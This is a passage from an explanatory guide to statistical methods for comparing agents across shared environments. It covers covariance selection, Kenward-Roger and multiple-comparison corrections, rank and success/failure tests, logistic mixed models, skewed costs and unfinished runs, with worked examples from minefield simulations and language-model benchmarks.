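A wrong choice may also do little harm. Yanosky simulated single groups of 10, 30 or 60 subjects with three or six measurements, generating data from seven structures and fitting nine. Each of the five criteria tested selected the true structure 51% to 54% of the time. Yanosky then identified substitutes for each true structure that kept the false-positive rate close to 5% and had power no more than ten percentage points below that of the correct model. Counting these substitutes as successes raised the success rate to about 69% for both AIC and BIC. Of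 the 14 substitutes, 13 were more complex than the true structure, and the other was CSH, which could replace UN.

The true structure may also be missing from the candidate list. In one of Guerin and Stroup's scenarios, the data followed ARH(1) with ρ = 0.25 plus a large random subject effect. When they fitted ARH(1) without the subject effect, AIC chose it in only 2.6% of data sets and most often chose UN instead. When they included the effect, AIC chose the correct model 67.6% of the time. Leaving it out also distorted the estimates. The estimated variance at the first measurement averaged 10.15, but the true total was 7.50.

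For paired runs under ordered conditions, the candidate list should therefore include AR(1) and ARH(1) with a random environment effect. These models can be hard to fit. With default settings, SAS failed to fit ARH(1) plus a subject effect in 6% to 94% of Guerin and Stroup's data sets, depending on the scenario. Setting a lower bound of 0.001 on the variance estimates solved the problem in every case.

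No criterion shows when all the candidate structures are poor. According to Iowa State University's notes, AIC and BIC can only find "the best of a bad lot". The notes suggest plotting the correlation between pairs of measurements against the distance between them, which can reveal a pattern that none of the candidates captures.

### The Kenward-Roger adjustment

The Kenward-Roger adjustment, which accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated covariance matrix, has two parts.

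The first part corrects the standard errors. If the covariance matrix V were known, the estimated means would have the covariance matrix Φ = (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹. Replacing V with an estimate causes two errors. The estimated means vary more than Φ implies, by an amount Λ, because the weights given to the scores are also estimates. The calculated Φ also tends to be too small. For structures such as CS and UN, whose entries are simple sums of parameters, this second error is also approximately Λ, so the adjustment adds an estimate of 2Λ to the calculated Φ. Other structures, such as AR(1), need a further term.

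The second part corrects the F test by multiplying F by a scale factor and choosing the denominator degrees of freedom so that the result has approximately the mean and variance of an F distribution. The older Satterthwaite method adjusts only the degrees of freedom.

With complete data and a separate mean for each condition, the estimated means don't depend on V, so Λ is zero. The adjustment then matters mainly for F tests that involve several differences at once. Guerin and Stroup's results fit this explanation. With an unstructured matrix, comparisons between two measurement times had a false-positive rate of about 5% with or without the adjustment. The test of the interaction between treatment and time, which involves five differences, was very different. These are its false-positive rates when the data followed AR(1) with ρ = 0.75 plus a large subject effect:

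| Fitted structure | SAS default | Satterthwaite | Kenward-Roger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| ARH(1) with subject effect | 16% | 11% | 7% |
| UN | 22% | 22% | 6% |

Each rate comes from 500 data sets, so it could be off by about two to four percentage points. The adjustment nearly eliminates the excess for UN but doesn't help CS, because it corrects for uncertainty about a structure's parameters, not for choosing the wrong structure. Guerin and Stroup therefore recommend always using the adjustment and, when in doubt, choosing a somewhat more complex structure. They consider AIC the best compromise because BIC and CAIC more often select structures that are too simple.

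Yanosky compared the Kenward-Roger adjustment with three alternatives when the covariance structure was correct. With 10 subjects, the false-positive rate was 4.8% with Kenward-Roger, 7.2% with Satterthwaite and 8.9% with a method that divides the degrees of freedom into those between and within subjects. The "sandwich" estimator, which is meant to protect against a wrong covariance structure, gave 25.6%. With 60 subjects, the first three methods gave rates between 5.0% and 5.4%. A handout from Portland State University similarly recommends Kenward-Roger mainly for samples of fewer than 50, and especially fewer than 25.

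With few environments and many conditions, the adjustment is not enough to rescue an unstructured model, as Haverkamp and Beauducel's simulations showed.

### False positives after selection

Choosing a structure and testing the means on the same data can raise the false-positive rate further. By chance, some differences between conditions will look less variable in a sample than they really are. A criterion may then select a structure that fits this chance pattern, making the standard errors in the test of the means too small. The Kenward-Roger adjustment doesn't account for this, because it treats the structure as given.

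Gomez, Schaalje and Fellingham (2005), in *Performance of the Kenward–Roger Method when the Covariance Structure is Selected*, tested selection by AIC and BIC with 15 true structures and very small groups of three or five subjects. With the Kenward-Roger adjustment, the models with the best AIC or BIC always had false-positive rates above the target. BIC came closer to the target, contrary to what Guerin and Stroup's advice would suggest. With so few subjects, a more flexible structure may add more estimation error than it removes by fitting the true covariance more closely.

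Yanosky reports false-positive rates between 4.5% and 5% after selection by any of five criteria, but calculated them indirectly. For each true structure, Yanosky multiplied the percentage of data sets in which a criterion chose each candidate by that candidate's false-positive rate over all data sets, then added the results. This would miss any tendency for a criterion to choose a candidate in the data sets where that candidate's standard errors are too small. The calculation shows that the criteria usually choose structures that are adequate on average, but it doesn't measure any increase in false positives from choosing and testing on the same data.

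Robertson's 1996 thesis, which Yanosky also reviews, counted false positives separately for each structure that AIC chose. The experiments had four groups of ten subjects, five measurements and three candidate structures. The false-positive rate was 8.2% overall, 5.2% when AIC chose CS and 14.9% when it chose UN. Robertson didn't use the Kenward-Roger adjustment, so much of the excess probably comes from the test rather than the selection.

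Selection is therefore a known problem with groups of three to five subjects, and these studies leave its size uncertain for larger experiments. An experimenter with a simulator can avoid it by choosing the structure on pilot environments and testing the means on new ones. If running new environments is impractical, the experimenter can measure the problem with the bootstrap described earlier by repeating both the selection and the test on every resample. The proportion of resamples with significant results estimates the false-positive rate of the whole procedure.

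### When selection is worth the trouble

An experimenter who has many more environments than conditions can skip selection and use UN with the Kenward-Roger adjustment or Hotelling's test. In Yanosky's simulations with three or six conditions, UN kept the false-positive rate close to 5% at every sample size, and its power was only one to three percentage points lower than CSH's. The minefield comparisons had four to seven conditions and 100 maps each, so UN would have been a safe choice for all six clutter types and would have made the disagreement over whether CS or ARH(1) fitted best irrelevant.

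Selection is more useful when UN has too many parameters for the available environments. With 30 ordered settings and 50 environments, for example, UN needs 465 covariance parameters, while AR(1) with a random environment effect needs only three. The experimenter should first rule out structures that don't suit the design, such as AR(1) for a list of unrelated agents, and then compare the rest by AIC. A likelihood-ratio test can be used to check a specific question, such as whether the variances differ.

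If several structures have similar AICs, Iowa State's notes recommend fitting all the reasonable ones and checking whether the comparisons of interest change. In their asparagus example, AR(1) had the lowest AIC at 333.1, followed by UN at 335.7, ARH(1) at 335.8 and CS at 337.0. The choice among these four hardly affected the comparison of harvesting intensities, but it changed the standard error for the difference between two years enough to matter in a borderline case. In that case, the experimenter should report the results under each plausible structure.

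## How can one tell which agents or settings differ?

The most dependable way to tell which agents or settings differ is to run a paired t-test on each comparison of interest and lower the significance level to allow for the number of tests. Tukey's method, which textbooks usually recommend, pools the noise from all pairs and therefore depends on sphericity. Neither method corrects for picking the best-looking settings from a long list and then testing only those on the same runs, so an experimenter who selects settings this way needs to test them in new environments.

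### What the overall test leaves open

A significant F means that at least one mean differs from the others. The course notes *Multiple Comparison Procedures and Family-Wise Error Rates* point out that it doesn't show which one, or how many. In the running table, an F of 40.7 could mean that planner A beats two equally good planners, or that all three differ.

Each pair tested at the 5% level adds another chance of a false finding. The probability of at least one false finding in a set of tests is the family-wise error rate. Penn State's *Tukey Test for Pairwise Mean Comparisons* calculates it as 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% for two tests and 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5% for six, the number of pairs among four agents. These figures assume independent tests, but comparisons that share an agent are correlated, so the true rate for four equally good agents is nearer 20%. If none of the 95 combinations of window and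 obstacle number in the 2012 minefield study really differed, testing all 4,465 pairs would still give about 220 significant results.

Pairwise comparisons are worth making even when F is not significant. In the earlier example with two similar planners and an unrelated one, the ordinary F was only 0.19, yet a paired t-test between the two similar planners gives t = 5. The methods below control the family-wise error rate without requiring a significant F first.

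### Tukey's method and its pooled variance

Tukey's method uses the distribution of the gap between the largest and smallest of k sample means when the true means are equal. If that gap rarely exceeds some threshold, no other gap will exceed it more often, so one threshold protects every pair. With n environments, the threshold is

q × √(residual mean square / n)

where q comes from a table of the studentized range. For three agents and 6 degrees of freedom, Purdue University's *Critical Values of Studentized Range Distribution(q) for Familywise ALPHA = .05* gives 4.339. The threshold for the running table is therefore 4.339 × √(2.00/4) = 3.07 units. The agents' means differ by 4, 5 and 9 units, so Tukey's method declares all three pairs different.

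Paired t-tests give a different answer. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/3 = 0.0167:

| Pair | Mean difference | Variance of the difference | Tukey 95% interval | p, paired t-test | Bonferroni 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B − A | 5 | 3.33 | 1.9 to 8.1 | 0.012 | 0.6 to 9.4 |
| C − A | 9 | 2.00 | 5.9 to 12.1 | 0.001 | 5.6 to 12.4 |
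| C − B | 4 | 6.67 | 0.9 to 7.1 | 0.053 | −2.3 to 10.3 |

Planner A still beats both others, but the difference between B and C is no longer significant. Tukey's method uses the average variance, 4.00, for every difference, and the difference between B and C varied much more than that. The paired tests also have only 3 degrees of freedom each, compared with 6 for the pooled estimate, which is why the Bonferroni interval for A and C is slightly wider than Tukey's even though the difference between A and C varied least.

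Four maps are too few to show whether the three variances really differ. If they did, and the experiment had hundreds of maps, Tukey's method would find a difference between equally good planners B and C about 7% of the time, more than the 5% meant to cover all three comparisons together. If A and C were equally good, the rate for that pair would be only 0.1%, so the method would miss real differences between them. Adding maps fixes neither problem, because the pooled variance stays wrong for both pairs. The Bonferroni intervals would be 28% narrower than Tukey's for A and C and 32% wider for B and C.

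Maxwell (1980) simulated five procedures in *Pairwise Multiple Comparisons in Repeated Measures Designs* and found that Tukey's gave too many false positives when sphericity did not hold. Weighing false positives against missed differences, Maxwell recommended the Bonferroni method with a separate error term for each pair.

Correcting the degrees of freedom of the overall F doesn't protect the pairwise tests. Howell's *Multiple Comparisons with Repeated Measures* explains that a correction calculated from all the conditions fits poorly when a test uses only some of them. It advises running as few comparisons as possible and using only the data from the two conditions being compared.

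Users may not notice whether their software compares pairs using a common variance or a separate variance for each pair. In the statistics program Prism, a user who chooses not to assume sphericity gets the Greenhouse-Geisser correction for the overall test and paired t-tests for the pairs. But according to Prism's maker, GraphPad, the program always assumes sphericity when it fits a mixed model. A user who switches to the mixed model because some runs are missing therefore goes back to a common variance.

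### Holm's improvement on Bonferroni

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed how to gain power over Bonferroni at no cost in false positives. With m tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is larger, stop and declare nothing significant.
3. Otherwise, declare that difference significant and compare the next p-value with 0.05/(m − 1), then 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
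4. Stop at the first p-value that is too large. It and all later ones are not significant.

In the running table, 0.001 is below 0.0167 and 0.012 is below 0.025, but 0.053 is just above 0.05. The conclusions are the same as with Bonferroni, although the comparison of B and C came much closer to significance.

The procedure limits the chance of rejecting any true null hypothesis to 5%. If t of the m null hypotheses are true, it can reject at most the m − t false ones before it first rejects a true one, so the threshold at that point is at most 0.05/t. The chance that at least one of the t true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

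Holm's procedure improves most on Bonferroni when some differences are obvious, because their null hypotheses are rejected first and leave fewer tests to correct for. Holm's example has ten hypotheses: four true, four grossly false and two moderately false. Bonferroni rejects both of the moderately false ones 43.9% of the time, and Holm's procedure does so 56.5% of the time. Holm concludes that the procedure should replace Bonferroni for testing, but it doesn't yield narrower confidence intervals, so an experimenter who wants to report the size of each difference still needs the Bonferroni intervals.

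### Fewer and better questions

Tukey's threshold can be used without a pooled variance. Howell calculates an ordinary paired t for each pair of conditions and compares it with q/√2, which puts Tukey's q on the scale of t. For four conditions and 100 subjects, this threshold is 2.62, slightly lower than the Bonferroni threshold of 2.69 for all six pairs. If the experimenter names only three comparisons in advance, the Bonferroni threshold drops to 2.44, so planning the comparisons can matter more than the choice of correction.

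For ordered settings, Howell recommends testing the trend. This is often more useful than pairwise tests because it shows how path length changes as obstacles increase, whereas whether path lengths at 40 and 50 obstacles differ significantly depends mostly on the number of maps. For obstacle numbers of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, we multiply the five path lengths from each map by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and add them up. A one-sample t-test then shows whether the average of these sums differs from zero, i.e., whether paths lengthen overall. The weights 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2 test whether the trend bends. Each test uses only one number per map, so neither requires sphericity.

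In random clutter, the longest mean path at each obstacle number was 147.9, 171.6, 179.0, 179.1 and 177.0 units. The two weighted sums are 65.8 and −58.8, which reflect a rise that levels off and then a slight fall. Testing these two sums would be more informative about these settings than running ten pairwise tests.

### Comparing each agent with the best

An experimenter who only wants to choose the best agent can use multiple comparisons with the best, a method that Jason Hsu introduced in 1981. It estimates how far each agent is from the best of the others, without testing whether the second-best beats the third. Nakayama explains that for k agents this takes k − 1 comparisons instead of k(k − 1)/2, which makes the confidence intervals narrower.

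For path lengths, where shorter is better, we subtract the shortest mean among the other agents from each agent's mean and add a margin on either side. If the resulting interval excludes zero, we extend it to zero. We identify an agent as the best, or tied for best, if the upper end of its interval is zero. If the lower end is zero, the upper end shows how much longer the agent's mean path could be than the best agent's.

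With the pooled variance, the margin in the running table is 2.34 units, compared with 3.07 for Tukey's method. A's interval runs from −7.3 to 0, B's from 0 to 7.3 and C's from 0 to 11.3. Using separate variances and a Bonferroni correction gives almost the same intervals, with 7.9 in place of 7.3. Both versions identify A as the best planner. The noisy difference between B and C, which caused the disagreement earlier, hardly matters here because neither is a candidate for the best.

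### How simulation researchers modelled shared random numbers

Common random numbers make differences between systems less variable, but they complicate simultaneous confidence intervals. Nelson and Hsu, in *Control-Variate Models of Common Random Numbers for Multiple Comparisons with the Best* (1993), write that exact inference is "typically impossible" with more than two systems. The intervals depend on how the differences vary together, and common random numbers can produce almost any pattern of joint variation.

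One solution is to assume a convenient covariance pattern. Schruben and Margolin modelled the effect of common random numbers with compound symmetry in 1978, and Nelson replaced this in 1993 with the weaker assumption of sphericity. Under sphericity, any two differences from the best system have a correlation of one half, as they do for independent systems with equal variances, so tables for independent systems still apply. In Nelson's simulations, mentioned earlier, intervals based on this assumption performed well with positive covariances.

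Nelson and Hsu modeled the shared randomness directly, using regression to explain each system's output by quantities calculated from the simulation's random inputs, such as the average time between arrivals in a queue. Yang and Nelson had already adapted Tukey's method and comparisons with the best to common random numbers in *Using Common Random Numbers and Control Variates in Multiple-Comparison Procedures* (1991).

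*Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation* (Nelson and Matejcik, 1995) offers two procedures. The first, a Bonferroni procedure, never exceeds its stated error rate. The second is exact under a specific dependence structure but "may be slightly liberal otherwise". Both also select a system, with a guaranteed probability of choosing the best one if it leads by at least an amount the experimenter specifies.

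Nakayama's experiment with four queues, described earlier, also covered shorter runs and queues that shared only their arrivals. The mean time between arrivals was 1, and the mean service times were 0.3, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5. The table shows how often all four 90% intervals were correct, either assuming sphericity or using separate variances with a Bonferroni correction:

| Run length | All randomness shared: sphericity | All randomness shared: Bonferroni | Only arrivals shared: sphericity | Only arrivals shared: Bonferroni |
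|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0% | 69.2% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
| 1,000 | 72.8% | 85.4% | 84.0% | 91.7% |
| 10,000 | 82.1% | 92.6% | 85.1% | 90.1% |
| 100,000 | 82.6% | 94.2% | 87.5% | 91.9% |

With all randomness shared, both methods did badly in short runs. They treat the five stretches of each run as independent, but a queue that is long at the end of one short stretch is still long at the start of the next. Environments with their own seeds don't have this problem.

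Longer runs fixed the Bonferroni method's shortfall but not that of the sphericity method, which barely improved between run lengths of 10,000 and 100,000. The remaining shortfall probably comes from the sphericity assumption itself. The sphericity method did better when the queues shared only their arrivals. This is probably because full sharing cancels most of the noise between two similar queues but much less between two dissimilar ones, which makes the variances of the differences more unequal. If so, a pooled variance may be least appropriate in the best-paired experiments.

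Nakayama advises using the Bonferroni method for at most five systems, because with more systems the correction eventually outweighs the benefit of common random numbers. That advice suits an experiment with only five stretches per run, where going from four systems to 95 would raise the multiplier for the standard error from 2.5 to 7.1. With 100 separate environments, the multiplier would rise only from 1.9 to 3.2, so comparing many agents is much less of a problem.

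### Which minefields delayed the agent most?

Aksakallı and Ceyhan used Tukey's method to compare the best settings of their four obstacle forms. The mean path lengths were:

| Clutter | V-shaped | Straight | W-shaped | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 178.93 | 175.93 | 172.22 | 154.36 |
| Inhomogeneous Poisson | 188.96 | 170.40 | 173.60 | 155.46 |
| Matérn | 184.39 | 173.23 | 171.21 | 150.59 |
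| Thomas | 181.48 | 176.15 | 177.56 | 143.09 |
| Hardcore | 190.29 | 174.43 | 177.04 | 163.86 |
| Strauss | 188.56 | 179.45 | 177.56 | 158.94 |

In random clutter, scattering obstacles over the whole field was clearly worst. The V-shaped, straight and W-shaped strips did not differ significantly from one another, and the smallest p-value was 0.0645, for V-shaped against W-shaped. Aksakallı and Ceyhan recommend the V-shaped settings or the best straight one, whichever is cheaper. In inhomogeneous Poisson, Matérn and hardcore clutter, V-shaped strips were significantly better than every other form. In Strauss clutter, their advantage over straight strips was not significant (p = 0.0745).

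If these tests used a pooled variance, p-values this close to 0.05 are hard to interpret, because the variances in both types of clutter were clearly unequal. A non-significant difference also does not make two forms interchangeable. In the real minefield with 12 mines, V-shaped strips delayed the agent by 0.70 units more than W-shaped ones (p = 0.0378) and by 0.88 units more than the whole-field layout (p = 0.2127). The larger difference was not significant because the whole-field layout had 100 runs and the W-shaped strips had 500.

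### Picking the winner and testing it on the same runs

The means in the table are also likely to be too high. For each clutter type, Aksakallı and Ceyhan picked the combinations with the longest paths from 95 candidates, then tested them on the same runs. A combination can rank first because it tends to produce long paths or because its obstacles happened to fall in awkward places in those 100 runs, and usually both contribute.

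By a rough calculation, this bias could exceed the V-shaped form's 3-unit lead over straight strips in random clutter. The fitted models for random clutter imply a standard deviation of about 50 units per run, and the pilot suggested a correlation of about 0.4. The variation that settings don't share then gives each mean a standard error of 50 × √0.6 / √100 = 3.9 units. If all 95 combinations were equally good, the highest mean would on average be about 2.5 standard errors, or 9.6 units, above the truth. If only ten combinations were close enough to compete for the highest mean, the bias would still be about 6 units.

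The forms also had unequal numbers of combinations. The straight form had 40 (eight windows by five obstacle numbers), the V and W forms had 25 each, and the whole field had only five. Even if every combination were equally good, the best of 40 would beat the best of five by about 4 units on average. A new agent gets the same kind of advantage when an experimenter tunes it over dozens of settings and compares its best result with a baseline run at only one.

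Correcting for the six comparisons among four forms doesn't remove the bias from choosing the best-scoring settings, because the correction doesn't account for the settings that were rejected. Suppose an experimenter takes the best-scoring of 95 equally good settings and compares it with one chosen in advance, using an ordinary paired t-test on the same runs. The best-scoring setting will come out significantly better about 40% of the time.

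Some of the 2012 conclusions hold up after allowing for selection. The whole-field layout trailed by 10 to 38 units, more than selection is likely to explain. V-shaped strips came first in all six types of clutter, each with its own maps, and the V and W forms had equal chances to benefit from luck. On the real minefield, a V-shaped strip with 50 obstacles near the start also gave the longest mean path of the 95 combinations. The same combination had come first in Matérn and hardcore clutter. The general advantage of V-shaped strips with many obstacles is therefore credible for this agent, but the exact best setting and the size of its lead are much less certain.

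Choosing the settings on one set of environments and testing them on another avoids this problem. Luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the new means are unbiased and only the comparisons among the finalists need correcting. Aksakallı and Ceyhan had 30 finalists across the six clutter types. Running each on 100 new maps would have taken 3,000 runs, adding about eight hours to the original 150.

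If new environments are impossible, the experimenter can select on half of the existing ones and test on the other half. The experimenter can also correct for all 4,465 pairs. This is valid because intervals that are correct for every pair at once are also correct for whichever pair looks most interesting. But with 100 maps it requires a t of about 4.6, compared with 2.7 for six comparisons on new maps, so detecting the same difference would take nearly three times as many maps.

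## When is another analysis a better choice?

Another analysis is better when average scores mean little, for example because some runs never finish or the environments score on different scales. There are also methods designed for success-or-failure outcomes and for repeated runs of an unpredictable agent. Unequal variances alone are a weak reason to switch, because a corrected F test already allows for them.

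### Demšar's objection and the Friedman test

In machine learning, Demšar (2006) makes the best-known case against repeated-measures ANOVA in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. Researchers compare classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on a collection of data sets, which correspond to the environments in a simulation study. Accuracies may not be normally distributed across data sets, but Demšar considers this a minor problem. The more serious objection is that learning algorithms respond so differently to different data that there is no reason to expect sphericity. Violations do even more harm to follow-up tests such as Tukey's. Demšar also doubts that averages make sense when the data sets have little in common, since a two-point difference in accuracy may be trivial on one and important on another.

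Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which Milton Friedman published in 1937. It ranks the k agents within each of n environments, giving tied agents the average of their ranks, and compares the agents' mean ranks R:

χ² = [12n / (k(k + 1))] × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)²/4]

In the running table, A has the shortest path on all four maps, B the second shortest and C the longest, so their mean ranks are 1, 2 and 3. The squares of these ranks add up to 14, so χ² = 4 × (14 − 12) = 8, the largest value possible with three agents and four maps. If the agents were equally good, all six orders would be equally likely on each map, and the chance of the same order on all four maps would be 6 × (1/6)⁴ = 0.0046.

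The usual chi-square approximation, with k − 1 degrees of freedom, gives p = 0.018, so with few maps it is better to use exact tables. Demšar prefers a version by Iman and Davenport that is less conservative:

F = (n − 1)χ² / [n(k − 1) − χ²]

The repeated-measures F statistic has k − 1 and (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom, but it can't be used here because its denominator is zero.

Demšar uses the Nemenyi test, which is Tukey's method for ranks, to find out which agents differ. Two agents differ if their mean ranks are at least q√(k(k + 1)/(6n)) apart. For three agents q is 2.343, so the threshold for the running table is 1.66. By this test A and C differ but A and B don't, although a paired t-test found a difference between A and B.

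The Nemenyi test can have low power even with more environments. Demšar compares four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets. The overall test is significant (F = 3.69, against a critical value of 2.85), but no pair reaches the Nemenyi threshold. If the researcher had planned only to compare the three tuned versions with the untuned one, Holm's procedure would have found two of them better.

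### What ranks discard

Demšar's statistical objections apply to the ordinary F test and to Tukey's pooled variance. They are much weaker against the corrected F tests, Hotelling's test and mixed models described earlier, which all relax the sphericity assumption. Demšar also had a different setting in mind, with between five and 30 data sets from unrelated sources, while a simulator can supply hundreds of maps from one generator, with every path length in the same units.

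The Friedman test uses only ranks, so it ignores the size of the differences. Its result for the running table would be the same whether C's paths were one unit longer than B's or a thousand. When the data are normal with compound symmetry and there are many environments, the test needs about 40% more environments than the F test to reach the same power with three agents, and about 15% more with ten. In practice the two tests usually agree. Friedman applied both to 56 problems, and Demšar reports that they disagreed in six at the 5% level. Only the Friedman test was significant in four of those, and only ANOVA in the other two.

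Which of the two tests is better can also depend on what the experimenter wants to know. Suppose one planner's path is 2 units shorter than another's on nine maps out of ten and 100 units longer on the tenth. It ranks first on nine maps, but its mean path is 8.2 units longer. An experimenter who cares about total distance should compare means, while ranks are better for finding out which planner usually wins.

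A rank test also makes an assumption about covariance, because its p-value is calculated as if every ranking of equally good agents were equally likely. This assumption fails when two of three agents are almost identical versions of one planner and the third is unrelated. The third then nearly always ranks first or last, even if all three are equally good. With many maps, the Friedman test then gives about 6.0% false positives and the uncorrected F test about 8.3%.

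Another weakness of Nemenyi comparisons is that the gap between two agents' mean ranks depends on which other agents are compared. If the running table had three more planners that always finished between A and B, the gap between A and B would grow from 1 to 4 and exceed the new threshold of 3.77. A and B would then differ significantly, even though neither had been run again.

For two agents, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the paired differences by absolute size, then compares the rank sums of the positive and negative differences. Ranking keeps some information about size and limits the influence of extreme values. With four maps, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.125, and the test needs at least six maps to reach significance at the 5% level.

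Rank-based methods remain popular for evaluating language models. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package designed to favor them because pass/fail results and ratings are rarely normally distributed. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 test items. Based on simulations, Arawjo also warns against bootstrap confidence intervals with fewer than 100 items. This warning is compatible with the earlier finding about the bootstrap, which concerned a significance test.

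### Success or failure

Many agent tasks simply succeed or fail. For two agents in the same environments, McNemar's test uses only the environments where one succeeded and the other failed. Here is an invented example with 100 maps:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 60 | 18 |
| A fails | 7 | 15 |

The 75 maps where both agents had the same result don't help distinguish them. If the agents were equally good, each of the other 25 maps would be equally likely to favor either one. The test statistic is (18 − 7)²/(18 + 7) = 4.84, which gives p = 0.028 from the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom and 0.043 from the exact binomial calculation. Comparing the success rates, 78% and 67%, as if they came from different maps would give p = 0.08.

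Cochran's Q extends the test to k agents. If C is the number of successes for an agent, R the number of agents that succeed in an environment, and T the total number of successes, then

Q = (k − 1)(kΣC² − T²) / (kT − ΣR²)

with k − 1 degrees of freedom. An environment where every agent succeeds or every agent fails adds nothing to the denominator.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open language models on 1,497 multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Repeated-measures ANOVA, with each question treated as an environment, gave F = 4.45 (p = 0.0005), while plain ANOVA on the same answers gave F = 2.90 (p = 0.013). The ratio of the two F values implies a correlation of about 0.35 between models.

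The Friedman test gave a chi-square of 22.2 and the same p-value as the repeated-measures ANOVA, which Mandujano Reyes presents as a robustness check. But on right-or-wrong scores, the Friedman test corrected for ties is Cochran's Q, and Q can be calculated directly from F:

Q = n(k − 1)F / (n − 1 + F)

With 1,497 questions, six models and an F of 4.45, this formula also gives 22.2. The two results had to agree, because in any environment with both successes and failures, the average ranks of the two groups are k/2 apart, so ranking only rescales the scores. Their agreement is therefore not evidence about whether the F test was trustworthy. The large number of questions is better support for the test.

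Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction and three after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. Two of those three also differed significantly in a mixed model with random effects for subject and question. The third had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the cut-off of 0.0033.

Mandujano Reyes first fitted the mixed model with a random effect for subject alone, which lost most of the benefit of pairing. The standard error of a difference between models was 0.0157, and adding a random effect for each question lowered it to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from paired tests.

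Even the full statistical model leaves out the uncertainty that arises when differences between models' scores vary by subject. Its subject effect is the same for all models, so it cancels when we subtract one model's score from another's. If some models are better at mathematics and others at law, generalising to new subjects also requires an interaction between model and subject, which has to be estimated from only 14 subjects. The interaction matters less if we are interested only in these 14.

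### Logistic mixed models

A logistic mixed model gives each agent and each environment an effect on the log-odds of success, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of success. This keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. An effect of 0.69 doubles the odds, which raises a 50% chance of success to 67% but a 95% chance only to 97.4%. The same effect therefore changes the probability by more percentage points on tasks of medium difficulty than on very easy or very hard ones.

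Such a model can include other factors and allows unequal numbers of runs. For instance, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) modelled accuracy over repeated runs of each prompt, with a random effect for every prompt, and reported the results as odds ratios.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, tested the approach for NIST on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The mixed model's estimates of accuracy over the wider population of similar questions were close to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as how question difficulty is distributed.

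The statistical model also separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. In an example from NIST, a set of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On judging whether arguments were logically valid, the questions were closer in difficulty, but answers to the same question varied more. More runs per question would therefore help more on the logic task, while more questions would help more on the table task.

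### Skewed costs

Costs and running times often have a long right tail, and taking logarithms makes them more symmetrical. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the analysis estimates how many times as much one agent costs as another. Ratios are a natural scale for large differences. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with one coding agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because the agents differed in how much of their input came from a cache.

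Analysing the logarithms of costs can make the more expensive agent look cheaper. Suppose one agent always costs $2 per run, while another costs $1 nine times out of ten and $50 the tenth time. An analysis of logarithms compares geometric means, and the second agent's is only $1.48, although its average cost is $5.90. Someone paying for thousands of runs should compare ordinary means and use enough environments for the corrected F test or paired t-test to be reliable despite the skew.

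### Runs that never finish

Leaving out unfinished runs can make a worse agent look better. Tsybina, Antonova and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory*, simulated an agent that searches a grid for a goal and can see only its current position. They compared versions with and without a short-term memory of recently visited cells, in 1,000 trials per setting. The limit was 100 steps on the 3 × 3 grid and 1,000 on the 10 × 10 grid. Medians in this table cover only completed runs:

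| Grid | Without memory: finished | Without memory: median steps | With memory: finished | With memory: median steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, no learning | 46.0% | 3 | 100% | 5 |
| 10 × 10, open | 45.9% | 273 | 99.9% | 60 |
| 10 × 10, 40% walls | under 46% | 188.5 | 96.2% | 101.5 |

On the small grid, the agent without memory appears faster, with a median of 3 steps against 5, because it usually reached the goal only when it started nearby, before it began going round in circles. The agent with memory also completed the harder trials, which raised its median. A simple wall-following rule on the open 10 × 10 grid is a more extreme case. It had a median of 5 steps but finished only 8.7% of its runs.

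Tsybina and colleagues removed this bias by comparing the agents only on tasks that both had completed. On those tasks, in mazes with 40% walls, the agent with memory needed a median of 23 steps and the agent without memory needed 188.5. This is about an eightfold advantage, compared with less than twofold based on the medians in the table. However, the comparison covers only the easier tasks, since the agent with memory needed a median of 101.5 steps over all the mazes it completed.

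To cover every task, the experimenter can count an unfinished run as longer than any finished one. On the small grid, fewer than half of the runs without memory finished, so their median is more than 100 steps, compared with 5 for the agent with memory. For the Friedman test, the experimenter can likewise rank unfinished runs last and treat them as tied. The experimenter can also record every unfinished run at the step limit and compare average steps. The agent without memory would then average at least 54 steps on the small grid, because 54% of its runs used all 100. This average depends on the limit, so the experimenter should choose the limit in advance and report it.

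Medical researchers use survival analysis when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. For agents, it plots the share of runs still unfinished after each number of steps, which preserves the whole pattern of finishing times. It also handles runs with different step limits, provided that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how well it was going.

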